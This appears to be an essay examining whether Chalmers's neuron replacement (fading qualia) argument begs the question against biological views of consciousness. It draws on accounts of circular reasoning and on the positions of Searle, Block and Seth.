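# Do Neuron Replacement Arguments Beg the Question Against Biological Views of Consciousness?

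## What does the neuron replacement argument claim?

The neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment about whether consciousness depends on the material of the brain. Imagine that the cells of a human brain are replaced, a few at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work, until the whole brain is silicon. Defenders of the argument conclude that the silicon brain would be exactly as conscious as the living one was. Zenon Pylyshyn, Steven Savitt and others discussed similar scenarios in the early 1980s, but later writers attack and repair the version David Chalmers published in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls it perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness does not require any particular material, and then tries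 to show where it fails.

Chalmers wanted to resolve a stand-off between conflicting intuitions. Ned Block had argued that the population of China could be organized to reproduce the pattern of activity in a brain, and that it would be bizarre to credit the result with a mind. John Searle had made a similar point about water-pipes. Chalmers answers that it seems just as strange for a mass of a hundred billion neurons to be conscious, yet it is. Such intuitions persuade only people who already share them, so with gradual replacement he tried to start from premises that someone undecided about silicon could grant. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, describes the intended audience similarly, as a person who worries that a silicon duplicate might have the wrong chemistry for experience even though it talks like a human. To accuse the argument of begging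 the question is to say that such a person has no reason to grant one of its premises unless she has already given up that worry.

### The terms

Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like to see, hear, feel or think something. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers counts a mental state as conscious when being in it feels like something. The throb of a headache is an experience, while reaching for an aspirin is behaviour that a machine could perform whether or not it felt pain.

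Functional organization is the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. On Chalmers's account, you specify one by listing the components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state and the system's output depend on the inputs and the previous states of all the components. A staircase light, for example, has two switches and a lamp, each with two states, and the lamp is on exactly when the switches point in different directions. Pipes, valves and a fountain could realize the same pattern as copper wire and a bulb, because the specification doesn't include materials.

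A functional isomorph of a person is a system that has the same functional organization as that person, described finely enough to fix all behavioural dispositions, and that is in corresponding states. The description must be fine because any two people's brains will probably match if we describe them only as two interacting hemispheres, however differently the people behave. Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons is likely to be fine enough. The states must correspond too, so a sleeping twin is not a functional isomorph of his waking brother, even if their brains match cell for cell. A machine with one chip for every neuron in your head, each in the state that corresponds to its neuron's current state, would be a functional isomorph of you.

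Organizational invariance is Chalmers's principle that every functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences exactly like that system's. By this principle, if you have a headache, a functional isomorph of you with a chip in place of each neuron has one that feels the same.

On a biological view, experience depends on living or neural material, or its specific chemistry, and not on functional organization alone. Mogensen draws an analogy with water, which is the liquid phase of H2O. Another clear, drinkable liquid would not be water, however well it served. Similarly, consciousness might be a particular organization of neural tissue, so that the same organization in another material would not be consciousness. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) thinks that something about our biological makeup, perhaps its electrochemical character, underlies experience. He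 thinks a simulation of conscious processing may lack consciousness, just as a simulated rainstorm is neither wet nor windy. Someone who holds a biological view can still give organization a large role and deny only that it is sufficient.

### From the basketball game to Robot

Chalmers describes a person at a basketball game who hears fans shouting all around, smells junk food, has a throbbing headache, and sees players in bright red and yellow uniforms. He constructs a series of systems that leads from this person to one made entirely of silicon.

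In the first case, a chip replaces a single neuron. Transducers convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and other devices convert the result into the electrical and chemical outputs that the neuron would have sent to neighbouring cells. In the second case, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and a standard digital connection between them makes the transducers there unnecessary. Later cases contain larger and larger blocks of silicon, with biochemistry remaining only at the edges of each block, and in the last case it plays no essential role anywhere. If glial cells (the brain's other main type of cell) turn out to play a part in the brain's processing, chips replace them as well. In every case, the system is connected to a body, receives its sensory input and moves it appropriately.

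Every system in the series is a functional isomorph of the person at the game, so they all cheer at the same moments and complain of a headache in the same words. Chalmers calls the fully silicon system Robot. Since the argument is a reductio ad absurdum, he first grants his opponent that Robot has no experience, then looks for absurd consequences in the cases between the person and Robot.

### The reasoning in steps

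In *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for students, Speaks (2018) reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that if an isomorph without experience is possible, then fading experience is possible. The second is that fading experience is not possible. Speaks covers the sudden loss of experience in the support for the first premise. The full argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, has no experience.
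2. A series of isomorphs connects the person with Robot, and each differs only slightly from the next.
3. Along the series, then, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades by degrees.
4. If it vanishes at a single step, the laws of nature contain a brute break unlike any that we know of. That is implausible.
5. If it fades by degrees, some system in the middle, Joe, is conscious, rational and unimpaired, and yet wrong about nearly everything he feels.
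6. That there could be such a being is implausible too.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers gives several reasons for step 4. If replacing one neuron could eliminate consciousness, we could switch a whole field of experience off and on by swapping that neuron for its chip and back again. Any point chosen for the break, such as half or a quarter of the brain, also looks arbitrary. We could even divide the replacement into smaller steps within the neuron, and then swapping a few molecules would have to eliminate the whole field of experience. He considers the objection that small causes often have large effects in nonlinear systems. He answers that the dependence in those systems may be steep but is still continuous, so there will be intermediate cases in which experience has partly faded.

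Block rejects the conclusion but accepts this step, adding that brains work through ensembles of neurons and that he knows of no accepted model of any brain process in which destroying a single neuron has massive effects. The point about blinking is weaker than the rest because, as Mogensen notes, some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in discrete frames with unnoticed gaps between them. If that is right, a blink would not be outlandish. The complaint about a break in natural law does not depend on the point about blinking.

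The argument therefore depends mostly on Joe's case. Where the person at the game sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a faded pink, and shades that the person can tell apart look alike to him. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a very mild twinge. He still exclaims over the vivid uniforms and grumbles about the noise, because as an isomorph he must say what the person would say. If functional organization fixes what a system judges or believes, as a functional account of judgment holds, then Joe sincerely but wrongly judges that his experiences are vivid.

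Robot's errors do not trouble Chalmers in the same way, because a system with no experience might well make false claims about having some, since in a sense there is nobody in there to be wrong. Joe, however, is conscious and would be mistaken about his own experience. In ordinary cases of reduced experience, function is reduced too. A person dropping off to sleep does not believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences, and a dog, whose experience of colour is less rich than ours, also discriminates fewer colours. In Joe only experience declines, which would amount to a "strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition". Chalmers thinks that we have little reason to expect one. In every familiar case, he says, conscious beings who are neither distracted nor irrational can generally judge their own experience accurately. He offers this as an empirical regularity, but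 nobody could check it in Joe's case by asking him, because he would give the same answers whether or not his experience had faded.

The systems in the series are separate cases and need not be stages in one patient's operation. Schwitzgebel, in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), retells the argument as a story about someone who would notice if their consciousness were fading during the replacement, which is a natural way to picture it. In the 1995 paper, though, Joe may have no earlier, brighter experience to compare with his present one, and he is mistaken about what he is feeling now.

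The argument also differs from the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Chalmers does not claim that replacing one neuron can never turn a conscious system into an unconscious one. As Mogensen reads him, he allows, at least for the sake of argument, that experience might dwindle until some last small change ends it. He objects to the dwindling itself, because it would make Joe systematically wrong about his own experience.

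### What kind of conclusion this is

"Possible" here means nomologically possible, that is, permitted by the actual laws of nature. Chalmers grants that we can conceive of Joe and of a Robot without experience, and there is arguably no contradiction in either. But we can also conceive of a world without relativity, and that is no evidence against relativity in ours. Chalmers asks whether a law in our world ties experience to functional organization. His answer, which he calls nonreductive functionalism, is that the right organization suffices for experience as a matter of natural law. This leaves open whether experience is anything over and above the physical, so a property dualist, who thinks that experience is a further, non-physical property of physical things, can accept it.

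The conclusion is also conditional. Schwitzgebel cites Rosa Cao, Block and Peter Godfrey-Smith for the claim that a strict silicon duplicate of a brain is probably impossible, because neural processing relies on low-level mechanisms, such as the diffusion of nitric oxide, that probably only the same chemistry can replicate. If they are right, there could be no Robot. Organizational invariance could still be true, since it concerns only systems that share an organization. Mogensen points out that it is consistent with a conscious brain having no isomorphs except those composed of neurons, glia and the like. But then it would not settle whether a silicon system could be conscious, and a defender of a biological view could accept it while conceding little.

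Where isomorphs are possible, the conclusion extends to systems very unlike brains. Chalmers runs the same series with tiny homunculi in place of the chips. He then has the homunculi take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single homunculus does all the work. If the causal organization survives, even as relations among marks on paper, the same reasoning suggests that the experience survives too. That experience would belong to the whole system, not to the homunculus. Some readers will take this as a reason to reexamine the premises.

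Chalmers is weighing plausibilities rather than offering a proof. He remarks that proof is generally unavailable in this field, since nobody can disprove even the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. An opponent can still deny that Robot is conscious, but "the cost is higher than one might have expected", because she must accept either a brute break in the laws of nature or the possibility of Joe. He compares the scenario with Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to deal with, even though it did not show which one is right. In 1995 Chalmers thought that a companion argument, in which a switch alternates between a neural circuit and a silicon one, was even stronger, but Mogensen reports that he has since come to prefer the fading version.

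Even an argument this modest can beg the question. If a biological view already gives its holders reason to expect beings like Joe, his case gives them no further reason to reject the view.

### Where the critics object

The charge of begging the question concerns steps 5 and 6. Joe is mistaken only if he believes what he says, and Chalmers relies on the functional account of judgment to conclude that he does. Searle had imagined a patient who knows that his experience is shrinking but has lost control of what he says.

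The word "unimpaired" in step 5 is just as contentious. Joe's causal machinery works as well as anyone's, but his introspection repeatedly gives him false beliefs about his own experience, and Block asks why that should not count as a pathology. He argues that anyone who answers that only the causal machinery matters is appealing to functionalism to defend functionalism.

Step 6 relies on the record of human self-knowledge, which comes entirely from people with biological brains. Schwitzgebel observes that a person who is undecided about whether silicon systems can be conscious does not trust Robot's reports of vivid experience to begin with. Joe is an intermediate case between Robot and the human being whose reports she does trust, so she could extend her distrust of Robot to him just as well as her trust in the human.

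## What would make the argument beg the question?

The phrase "begging the question" comes through Latin from Aristotle, and it originally applied to a debate between two people. One wants to persuade the other of a thesis and asks her to grant some premises. If he asks her to grant the thesis itself, he is begging for something he should have argued for. Fischer and Pendergraft (2013) repeat this history in *Does the Consequence Argument Beg the Question?* and think that the name now covers a family of related faults with a common core. Their paper is about free will, but their distinctions also apply to neuron replacement.

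### Accounts of the fallacy

An argument begs the question most plainly when its conclusion is one of its premises. "The shop must be shut, because it isn't open" doesn't help anyone who is wondering whether the shop is open. Philosophers seldom argue this plainly, so critics usually have to ask whether a premise amounts to the conclusion in different words. *Wilson On Circular Arguments* (1998) calls this the equivalence type of the fallacy and argues, against Wilson, that there is also a dependency type. In that type, the premise and the conclusion mean different things, but we cannot accept the premise unless we accept the conclusion.

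*Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) illustrates dependence with a loan application. The bank manager asks for a credit reference, and the applicant names a Mrs Smith. When the manager asks how he can tell that she is trustworthy, the applicant assures him that she is. "Mrs Smith is trustworthy" and "the applicant is trustworthy" are different claims, since either could be true without the other. But the manager has only the applicant's word that Mrs Smith is trustworthy, and he asked for the reference to find out whether he could trust the applicant.

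Philosophers disagree about what this dependence consists in. John Biro treats it as a relation between statements. On his view, an argument begs the question if nobody could be justified in believing one of its premises independently of the conclusion. David Sanford and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong look instead at how a particular arguer came by her beliefs. According to Ritola, Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes an argument, which is just a set of premises and a conclusion, from someone's use of it. He thinks someone begs the question when her belief in a premise depends on her belief in the conclusion or on her reason for believing it.

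The same words can then be a fallacy from one speaker and a good argument from another. Suppose a woman assumes Jones is a bachelor because of how he looks, infers that he has never married, and later forgets how she reached that conclusion. When a friend asks why she thinks Jones is a bachelor, she answers that he has never married. Her reasoning is circular, but she doesn't notice. A clerk who has read in the municipal register that Jones never married could give the same answer and would be giving a good reason.

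Ritola thinks we also need Biro's account. Suppose we knew that we lived either in a world where God makes our perceptions trustworthy or in one where a demon corrupts them. Nobody could then argue from a clear perception of God to God's existence, because we could trust the perception only if we already knew which world we were in. Two philosophers who believed neither the premise nor the conclusion could still see this fault, even though neither had based one belief on another.

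Each account suggests a different test for the case against Joe, the half-replaced isomorph who describes faint experiences as vivid. On Sinnott-Armstrong's account, we should ask why Chalmers himself finds such a being implausible. He appeals to the accuracy of self-knowledge in familiar cases, not to the thesis that functional organization suffices for experience, so he doesn't use the premise the way the woman uses her belief about Jones. On Biro's account, we should ask whether anybody could be justified in ruling Joe out without first being justified in thinking that silicon isomorphs are conscious. This question is harder to answer because it depends on all the possible reasons for ruling Joe out, not only the one Chalmers gives.

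In *Petitio Principii*, Sgaravatti treats circularity as relative to a person's evidence. On this account, an argument is circular for someone if, given their evidence, they need a justified belief in the conclusion in order to have a justified belief in the premises. The bank manager is in this position when the applicant vouches for Mrs Smith. If he then discovers that Mrs Smith has been the bank's own auditor for twenty years, he can trust her without relying on the applicant's word, and her reference becomes useful. Similarly, the replacement argument could be circular for some readers and not for others.

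Fischer and Pendergraft hold that an argument begs the question if and only if its proponent has no reason, independent of the conclusion, to accept the premise. They reject the proposal that an argument begs the question if no one would accept the premise without already being convinced of the conclusion, because that proposal makes a point about evidence depend on the psychology of particular people.

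They also distinguish begging the question in general from begging it against a particular audience. Suppose Tom tells a stranger that the bus leaves at nine, and points to the timetable on the wall. The stranger has a good reason to expect a bus at nine. Tom's sister suspects the company has changed the times and left the old timetable up. Pointing to the timetable gives her no reason to expect a bus at nine, because her doubt about the bus is also a doubt about the timetable. If Tom has nothing else to offer, he begs the question against her, but not against the stranger.

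Fischer and Pendergraft focus on begging the question in general because they think this fault is more basic. An argument that begs the question in general begs it against every audience, but the converse does not hold. Chalmers's critics usually make a narrower charge, that he begs the question against people who hold biological views or take them seriously. He could be guilty of that even if the argument were a good one for somebody else.

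### Why a valid argument need not be at fault

Fischer and Pendergraft open their paper with Peter van Inwagen's story about Roderick Chisholm, who was accused of circularity or of begging the question and remarked that he seemed to stand accused of "the fallacy of affirming the antecedent". Affirming the antecedent means reasoning from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", which is valid. If the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true too, so anyone who denies the conclusion has to deny at least one premise. If that were enough for begging the question, every valid argument would beg the question against everyone who rejected its conclusion, and the charge would be useless as a criticism.

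Suppose Ben believes his sister is in Rome. You tell him that she is in Paris, and that nobody can be in both cities at once. He has to reject one of these premises to keep his belief. But you have not begged the question, because you can show him a photograph she sent you this morning from the Eiffel Tower. The photograph gives him a reason to believe she is in Paris, and he can see that it is a good reason without first agreeing that she isn't in Rome.

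In the free will debate, critics have accused van Inwagen's Consequence Argument of begging the question. According to that argument, if determinism is true, our acts follow from the remote past and the laws of nature. Neither of those is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. David Lewis, who thought that we could be free even if determinism is true, called it "uninstructive" to learn that people with his view must deny one of the premises. A defender of a biological view can say much the same about Chalmers's case of Joe. She already knew that if Robot, the fully silicon isomorph, has no experience, then something in Chalmers's reasoning must be wrong. But so far she has only pointed out that the argument is valid and that she rejects its conclusion. To show that it begs the question, she also has to address the reasons for the premise she rejects.

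Vacchablogga, a blog that criticizes the fading argument at length, concedes that any deductively valid argument begins to look question-begging if you examine it long enough.

Begging the question is also different from having poor evidence. Ritola treats the fallacy as a special case of using an unwarranted premise. If the history of human self-knowledge only weakly supports Chalmers's premise about Joe, his argument is weaker than he thought. He begs the question only if the missing support would have to come from his own conclusion, or if doubting the conclusion would by itself remove the support he has. Critics sometimes switch between these two objections without saying so. The difference matters because more evidence about introspection could strengthen a poorly supported premise, but it wouldn't help if the premise depended on the conclusion.

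### The undecided listener

A committed audience is a poor test of either complaint, because people who are certain that functional organization suffices for experience, or that experience requires neurons, will accept or give up almost any premise to keep their view. Van Inwagen suggests a fairer test in *The Problem of Evil*. He thinks a philosophical argument succeeds if its proponent could, in an ideal debate, win over an audience of "ideal agnostics", who believe neither the conclusion nor its denial and don't initially lean towards either.

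*Evil and Philosophical Failure* objects that every philosophical argument fails by this standard, and describes a weaker model in which a neutral agnostic doesn't have to adopt the view. A weaker test would suit Chalmers, who is weighing plausibilities. It would be enough for him if the argument made an undecided person think Robot is more likely to be conscious than she had thought before.

That person is undecided about silicon, but she need not be undecided about everything, and an argument needs some premises she accepts. She may worry about silicon and still accept that conscious beings in general know roughly what they are feeling. But doubt about a conclusion can spread to a premise, as the example of Tom's sister shows. If, as Schwitzgebel thinks, the undecided person's worry about silicon also gives her a reason to doubt what a half-silicon being believes about himself, the argument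 can beg the question against her even though she has taken no side.

Arguments may have uses besides convincing people. In *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*, Davies (2008) borrows Frank Jackson's distinction between convincing someone and teasing something out, which means making explicit what was already implicit in someone's beliefs. Davies reports that Jackson describes a way an argument can be ill-suited to convincing. In *Una definición pragmática de la falacia de petición de principio*, Vilaró rejects Jackson's suggestion that arguing has any purpose besides rational persuasion.

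If Jackson is right, the replacement series could be useful even if it begged the question against biological views. It would reveal a commitment that holders of these views may not have noticed, since anyone who denies that Robot is conscious must allow for sudden loss, for Joe, or for judgments that functional organization does not fix. Chalmers's comparison with Schrödinger's cat fits this more modest purpose quite well, but he also wanted to break a stand-off, which requires convincing someone.

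### Structural coherence

Chalmers's claim about Joe reflects a wider view of how consciousness and cognition fit together. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* calls this view the principle of structural coherence, and chapter 6 of his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) develops it further. The principle links the structure of experience to the structure of awareness. In Chalmers's technical sense, a piece of information is in a person's awareness when it is directly available to guide all kinds of behaviour, including what she says. He argues in a 1995 commentary, listed among the *papers on consciousness* on his website, that this direct availability for global control is the cognitive correlate of experience. Because availability is a functional matter, Robot has exactly as much awareness as the person he duplicates, whether or not he has any experience.

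Chalmers's best-known evidence comes from colour. The colours we experience vary along three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and the visual system also analyses light along three axes. When we experience a difference between two shades, there is a corresponding difference in processing. The visual field also has a geometry, and the brain must carry matching spatial information for us to reach for what we see. The ordering of sounds and pains by intensity has a counterpart in processing too. People can usually report their experiences, and when information is directly available for report in this way, an experience usually accompanies it.

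*The Conscious Mind* adds two principles about judgment. Our judgments about our own experience are mostly correct, and when we have an experience, we can generally form the judgment that we have it. Chalmers relies on both principles to argue against the Joe case.

The evidence is less direct than in most sciences. In the summary of another paper, Chalmers says that we have no "consciousness meter", so the search for the neural basis of consciousness relies on bridging principles that we adopt before doing the experiments. A psychologist who finds that a volunteer's reports match her colour experience has normally learned about the experience from those reports. Vacchablogga points out that this easily becomes circular. We can't show that Dave is a reliable judge of his experience by noting that he judged he was experiencing redness and then assuming, because he is reliable, that he was.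 This worry applies to ordinary people, whether or not anyone ever builds a Robot.

Structural coherence counts against Joe only if it says that every difference in awareness has a counterpart in experience. Joe is an exception to that claim because his visual system still separates shades that look alike to him. He is not an exception to the converse, that every difference in experience has a counterpart in awareness, because he experiences fewer differences than his visual system registers.

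A uniform dimming would not break even this converse principle, because the relations of similarity and relative intensity could all survive if every experience became fainter in proportion. Chalmers needs Joe to lose distinctions as well, and he argues that some intermediate system must. If all the distinctions in a person's experience remained until they vanished together, the loss would again be sudden. He uses the same reasoning to explain why fading experience is absurd in a way that inverted experience is not. If a silicon isomorph saw blue where you see red, the intermediate systems might see something in between, but they could still experience every distinction they reported, so the structure would be intact and nobody would have to be systematically wrong.

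This also limits the fading argument. Chalmers admits that it shows at most that isomorphs of conscious beings have experience, not that they have the same experiences. He needs the companion argument about switching circuits to establish full organizational invariance.

The same converse principle can easily beg the question. If it applies to every system, it applies to Robot. All the information available for his reports would then have a counterpart in his experience, so he would be conscious, and the argument would not need to replace any neurons. Someone undecided about whether Robot is conscious has no reason to accept the principle in that form. She might accept a version restricted to conscious systems, on which whatever is available for global control in such a system shows up in its experience. This version still rules Joe out, but it applies to Robot only if he is conscious.

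### Human, general and isomorph coherence

The same distinction applies to claims about judgment. Human coherence is the claim that ordinary, attentive, unimpaired people are broadly right about their own experience. General coherence extends this to any conscious, rational, unimpaired being, whatever it is made of. Isomorph coherence is the claim that any functional isomorph of an ordinary, attentive, unimpaired person is right when it judges that it has vivid experience. This claim doesn't start by assuming that the isomorph is conscious. It is restricted to isomorphs of unimpaired people because an exact duplicate of someone with a delusion would presumably share the delusion.

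Vacchablogga makes a similar distinction. It identifies the key premise of the fading argument as the claim that no rational being without a functional pathology can be systematically out of touch with its experiences, which is close to general coherence. It contrasts this with a narrower claim, close to human coherence, that covers only beings that are, and always have been, made of the sort of material humans are made of. Opponents of the argument can accept the narrower claim. General coherence implies human coherence, because ordinary people are conscious, rational and unimpaired. But human coherence doesn't apply to Robot or Joe, so Chalmers's conclusion doesn't follow from it unless something justifies extending it to them.

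Isomorph coherence yields the conclusion almost at once, if we add a functional account of judgment:

1. The person at the basketball game judges that her experience is vivid.
2. Robot has the same functional organization and is in the corresponding state, so by the functional account he makes the same judgment.
3. By isomorph coherence, he is right.
4. So Robot has vivid experience.

We can reach this conclusion without replacing neurons one at a time, considering Joe, or ruling out a sudden loss of experience. The conclusion is not literally one of the premises, but it is very close. We can also reason in the other direction. Suppose that isomorphs of conscious people have experiences like theirs, and that ordinary people are right when they judge their experience to be vivid. If Robot judges that his experience is vivid, then by the functional account so does the person he duplicates.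 She is right, and his experience is like hers, so he is right too. Given those background assumptions, isomorph coherence and the claim that isomorphs share our vivid experience each imply the other. This is the equivalence type of the fallacy, or very close to it. If someone had separate evidence for isomorph coherence, that evidence would already support the conclusion, and the story about gradual replacement would be superfluous.

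General coherence is different because it concerns only conscious beings. If Robot has no experience, he is not a counterexample, however many false things he believes about himself. So general coherence doesn't imply that he is conscious. For example, we can imagine a world in which experience stays as rich as ever while chips replace all the neurons but one, and then disappears with the last neuron. Every conscious being in the series is right about its experience, so general coherence is true in that world. The functional account of judgment is also true there, even though Robot feels nothing.

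Chalmers has to exclude that world by other means, and he uses his objection to brute breaks in the laws of nature. He also needs the series. If neurons and chips could never work together, there could be human brains and silicon brains but nothing in between. Then general coherence could be true and no small change could ever extinguish experience, yet Robot could still have no experience. To people who doubt that the replacement is feasible, Chalmers replies that it will surely be possible between some systems, and he thinks it would be arbitrary if organizational invariance held only for those. This may or may not satisfy the doubter, but Chalmers would not need the reply if his claim about judgment settled the matter alone.

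The argument does not beg the question merely by assuming that a chip can replace a neuron. Chalmers stipulates only that the chip gives the same outputs for the same inputs, not that it does everything a neuron does, including whatever neurons do for experience. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the chemistry of the cell can grant this stipulation and still deny that the chip preserves experience.

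### An illustration with ten steps

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between the principles. Suppose chips replace a tenth of the brain at each of ten steps, and the vividness of experience falls by 0.1 at each step, from 1 in the original person to 0 in Robot. Every system in the series is an isomorph of the person, so on the functional account of judgment, judged vividness stays at 1 throughout. The error is the difference between judged and actual vividness. Suppose also that a being is broadly right about its experience if its error is at most 0.2, and that it is conscious if its actual vividness is above 0.

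| Step | Actual vividness | Judged vividness | Error | General coherence | Isomorph coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (person) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | broken | broken |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | broken | broken |
| 5 (Joe) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | broken | broken |
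| 6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | broken | broken |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | broken | broken |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | broken | broken |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | broken | broken |
| 10 (Robot) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | exempt | broken |

The two principles differ only in how they treat the last row. With isomorph coherence, that row alone produces a contradiction, because Robot makes a judgment that, under that principle, he cannot get wrong. With general coherence, the contradiction comes from steps 3 to 9 instead. Robot's error is the largest in the table, but general coherence does not apply to him because he has no experience to be right or wrong about.

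Given general coherence, the ban on sudden loss prevents the series from reaching a vividness of 0. General coherence requires every conscious system in the series to have a vividness of at least 0.8, since its judged vividness is 1 and its error can't exceed 0.2. An unconscious system has a vividness of 0, so no system can have a vividness between 0 and 0.8. A series that starts at 1 can therefore reach 0 only by falling at least 0.8 in a single step. If each step replaced one neuron, that single replacement would remove at least four-fifths of the original vividness. If the laws of nature rule out such a fall, every system in the series, including Robot, has a vividness of at least 0.8. This derivation of Robot's consciousness uses general coherence, the functional account of judgment, the series and the ban on sudden loss, and it fails if we remove any one of them.

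The tolerated error of 0.2 is arbitrary, but the derivation doesn't depend much on it. If we raise it to 0.5, steps 6 to 9 still violate general coherence, and Robot's vividness must be at least 0.5. Experience can fade in steps of 0.1 without violating the principle only if we raise the tolerated error to 0.9, which allows a conscious being to be wrong about nearly all the vividness it claims. So the derivation could work even if people are rather poor judges of their own experience, provided that whatever accuracy they have extends to the partly silicon systems.

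### What remains of the charge

An argument with isomorph coherence as its premise would be circular for practical purposes. Chalmers uses general coherence instead, since he objects to Joe's errors but not to Robot's. His argument is not circular in form, because no premise states or rewords the conclusion.

This answers the simplest version of the charge but not the versions that concern reasons. Vacchablogga presses one of these with an example. If someone had put your brain in a vat last night and fed it the usual signals, you would now be wrong about almost everything around you but as rational as you were yesterday. Rationality doesn't guarantee contact with reality in general, because your surroundings can change while your functional states stay the same. Vacchablogga infers that it could guarantee contact with your own experience only if your rationality or your functional states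 determined that experience, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. On that diagnosis, general coherence would depend on the conclusion, as Mrs Smith's good name depended on the applicant's. The diagnosis is correct only if there is no other reason to expect conscious beings to know their own experience, and we can't tell from the argument's form whether there is one.

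## Must a biological view deny that experience and judgment stay in step?

Biological views are about what experience requires. In *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, Saad calls the thesis that having experiences requires having biological states the "biological requirement". This thesis contains no claim about judgment. If a biological view were simply the denial that experience stays in step with judgment, the fading argument would beg the question just by assuming that the two stay in step, whatever the reasons for assuming it. To see whether the biological requirement conflicts with coherence, we have to work out what its holders should say about Robot and the partly silicon systems that lead up to him.

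If Robot has no experience and the functional account of judgment is correct, isomorph coherence is false, but general coherence can still be true. Only a system like Joe could be a counterexample to general coherence. We can't infer from the biological requirement alone whether there would be any such system, because that depends on the rest of the view, and biological views differ a good deal.

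### Searle

Searle's opposition to functionalism started with an argument about understanding language. In 1980 he imagined sitting in a room and following an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside take his answers for those of a fluent speaker, but he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running the right program isn't enough for understanding, and that brains produce minds through their specific causal powers. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) reports his later formulation, that conscious states are higher-level properties of lower-level neurobiological states. Searle treated whether anything other than neurons could have the necessary powers as an empirical question, and denied only that the right formal organization guarantees them.

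None of these grounds concerns the accuracy of introspection. Searle, the best-known biological naturalist, can also reject the functional account of judgment and so keep experience and judgment in step. If Robot understands his own words no better than the man in the room understands Chinese, then he exclaims over the bright uniforms without judging anything. Even isomorph coherence could then be true, because Robot would make no judgment about his experience and so could not be wrong about it. Searle's patient knows that his experience is shrinking while his mouth goes on reporting that all is well, so his judgment matches his experience even though his behaviour does not.

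### Block

Block's oldest reason is the case of the Chinese population. The people communicate by two-way radio and together control an artificial body for an hour, in the passage Pautz and Stoljar quote in their introduction to a volume of essays on Block. Chalmers discounts intuitions about such cases, but Block's doubt that the system feels anything doesn't depend on any claim about self-knowledge.

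Block gives a different reason in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). He distinguishes a role, which is an abstract pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, which is the mechanism that carries it out. Electronic circuits, relays and gears can all add numbers, and it doesn't matter which we use, but the mechanism might matter for consciousness. Block told the physicist Sean Carroll on a podcast that the mechanism matters to him more than the material, so neurons that worked in a similar way with different ions might do just as well. He speculates that the important mechanism could be the way the brain alternates between electrical signals within cells and chemical signals between them. He points to comb jellies, an ancient group of animals that have an almost purely electrical nervous system at one stage of life and that, in his view, never led to more complex animals.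 He admits that the evidence on early animal evolution is in flux.

He doesn't claim to have shown that biology is necessary. When we ask whether an unfamiliar being is conscious, he says, we have to extrapolate from ourselves, either from our computations or from the mechanisms underneath them. He sees no reason to prefer one to the other and gives each a probability of 50%.

The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* objects that Block has not found the crucial mechanism, and that any realizer will also play some lower-level causal role. This is a serious objection. If the mechanism affects behavior, a functional isomorph has to reproduce those effects, perhaps by other means. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how an experiment could identify it. The objection gives us reason to doubt Block's evidence, but it doesn't show that he started by denying that experience and judgment stay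 in step.

Block does reject general coherence, but mostly because of his theory of perception and less because of his biological view. Mogensen notes that Block accepts a theory much like Victor Lamme's, on which visual experience can arise from local activity at the back of the brain without any global pattern. If such a theory is combined with a biological requirement, chips in the visual areas should remove visual experience but leave the headache and the noise of the crowd. The resulting person would be conscious but would wrongly believe that he saw bright uniforms. Lamme's theory comes from research on perception, and even someone who accepted it and thought silicon could be conscious would have to allow that people can have visual experiences they can't report.

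### Seth

Seth uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. The claim doesn't require life to be carbon-based. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain continually guesses at the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they are wrong. Some of these guesses concern the state of the body, and they mainly serve to keep things like blood pressure within limits. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experience presents objects laid out in space.

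He then argues that we can't separate this regulation from the material that carries it out. Living cells are autopoietic, meaning they continually rebuild their own components and maintain their own boundaries. Even the firing of neurons may be partly maintenance, since a study Seth cites found that some spikes protect the cell from a build-up of damaging molecules. If there is no clear line in a brain between the hardware and what it does, it is harder to believe that the hardware is irrelevant.

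This is an independent reason, but it supports less than the full claim. Seth distinguishes stronger versions of biological naturalism from the thesis that we can understand human experience only in light of our nature as living organisms. A functionalist could accept that thesis and add that a machine regulating itself in the same way would also have feelings.

Seth also reports Block's 2019 charge that the replacement argument begs the question, and explains that if consciousness depends on its substrate, a person's experience would change as chips replaced the neurons. This shows only that the biological view is incompatible with Chalmers's conclusion. Seth adds that the person need not notice, because a change in experience isn't always an experience of change. That is a good reply to the version in which a patient fails to notice his experience fading, but not to the 1995 version, in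 which Joe is wrong about his present experience.

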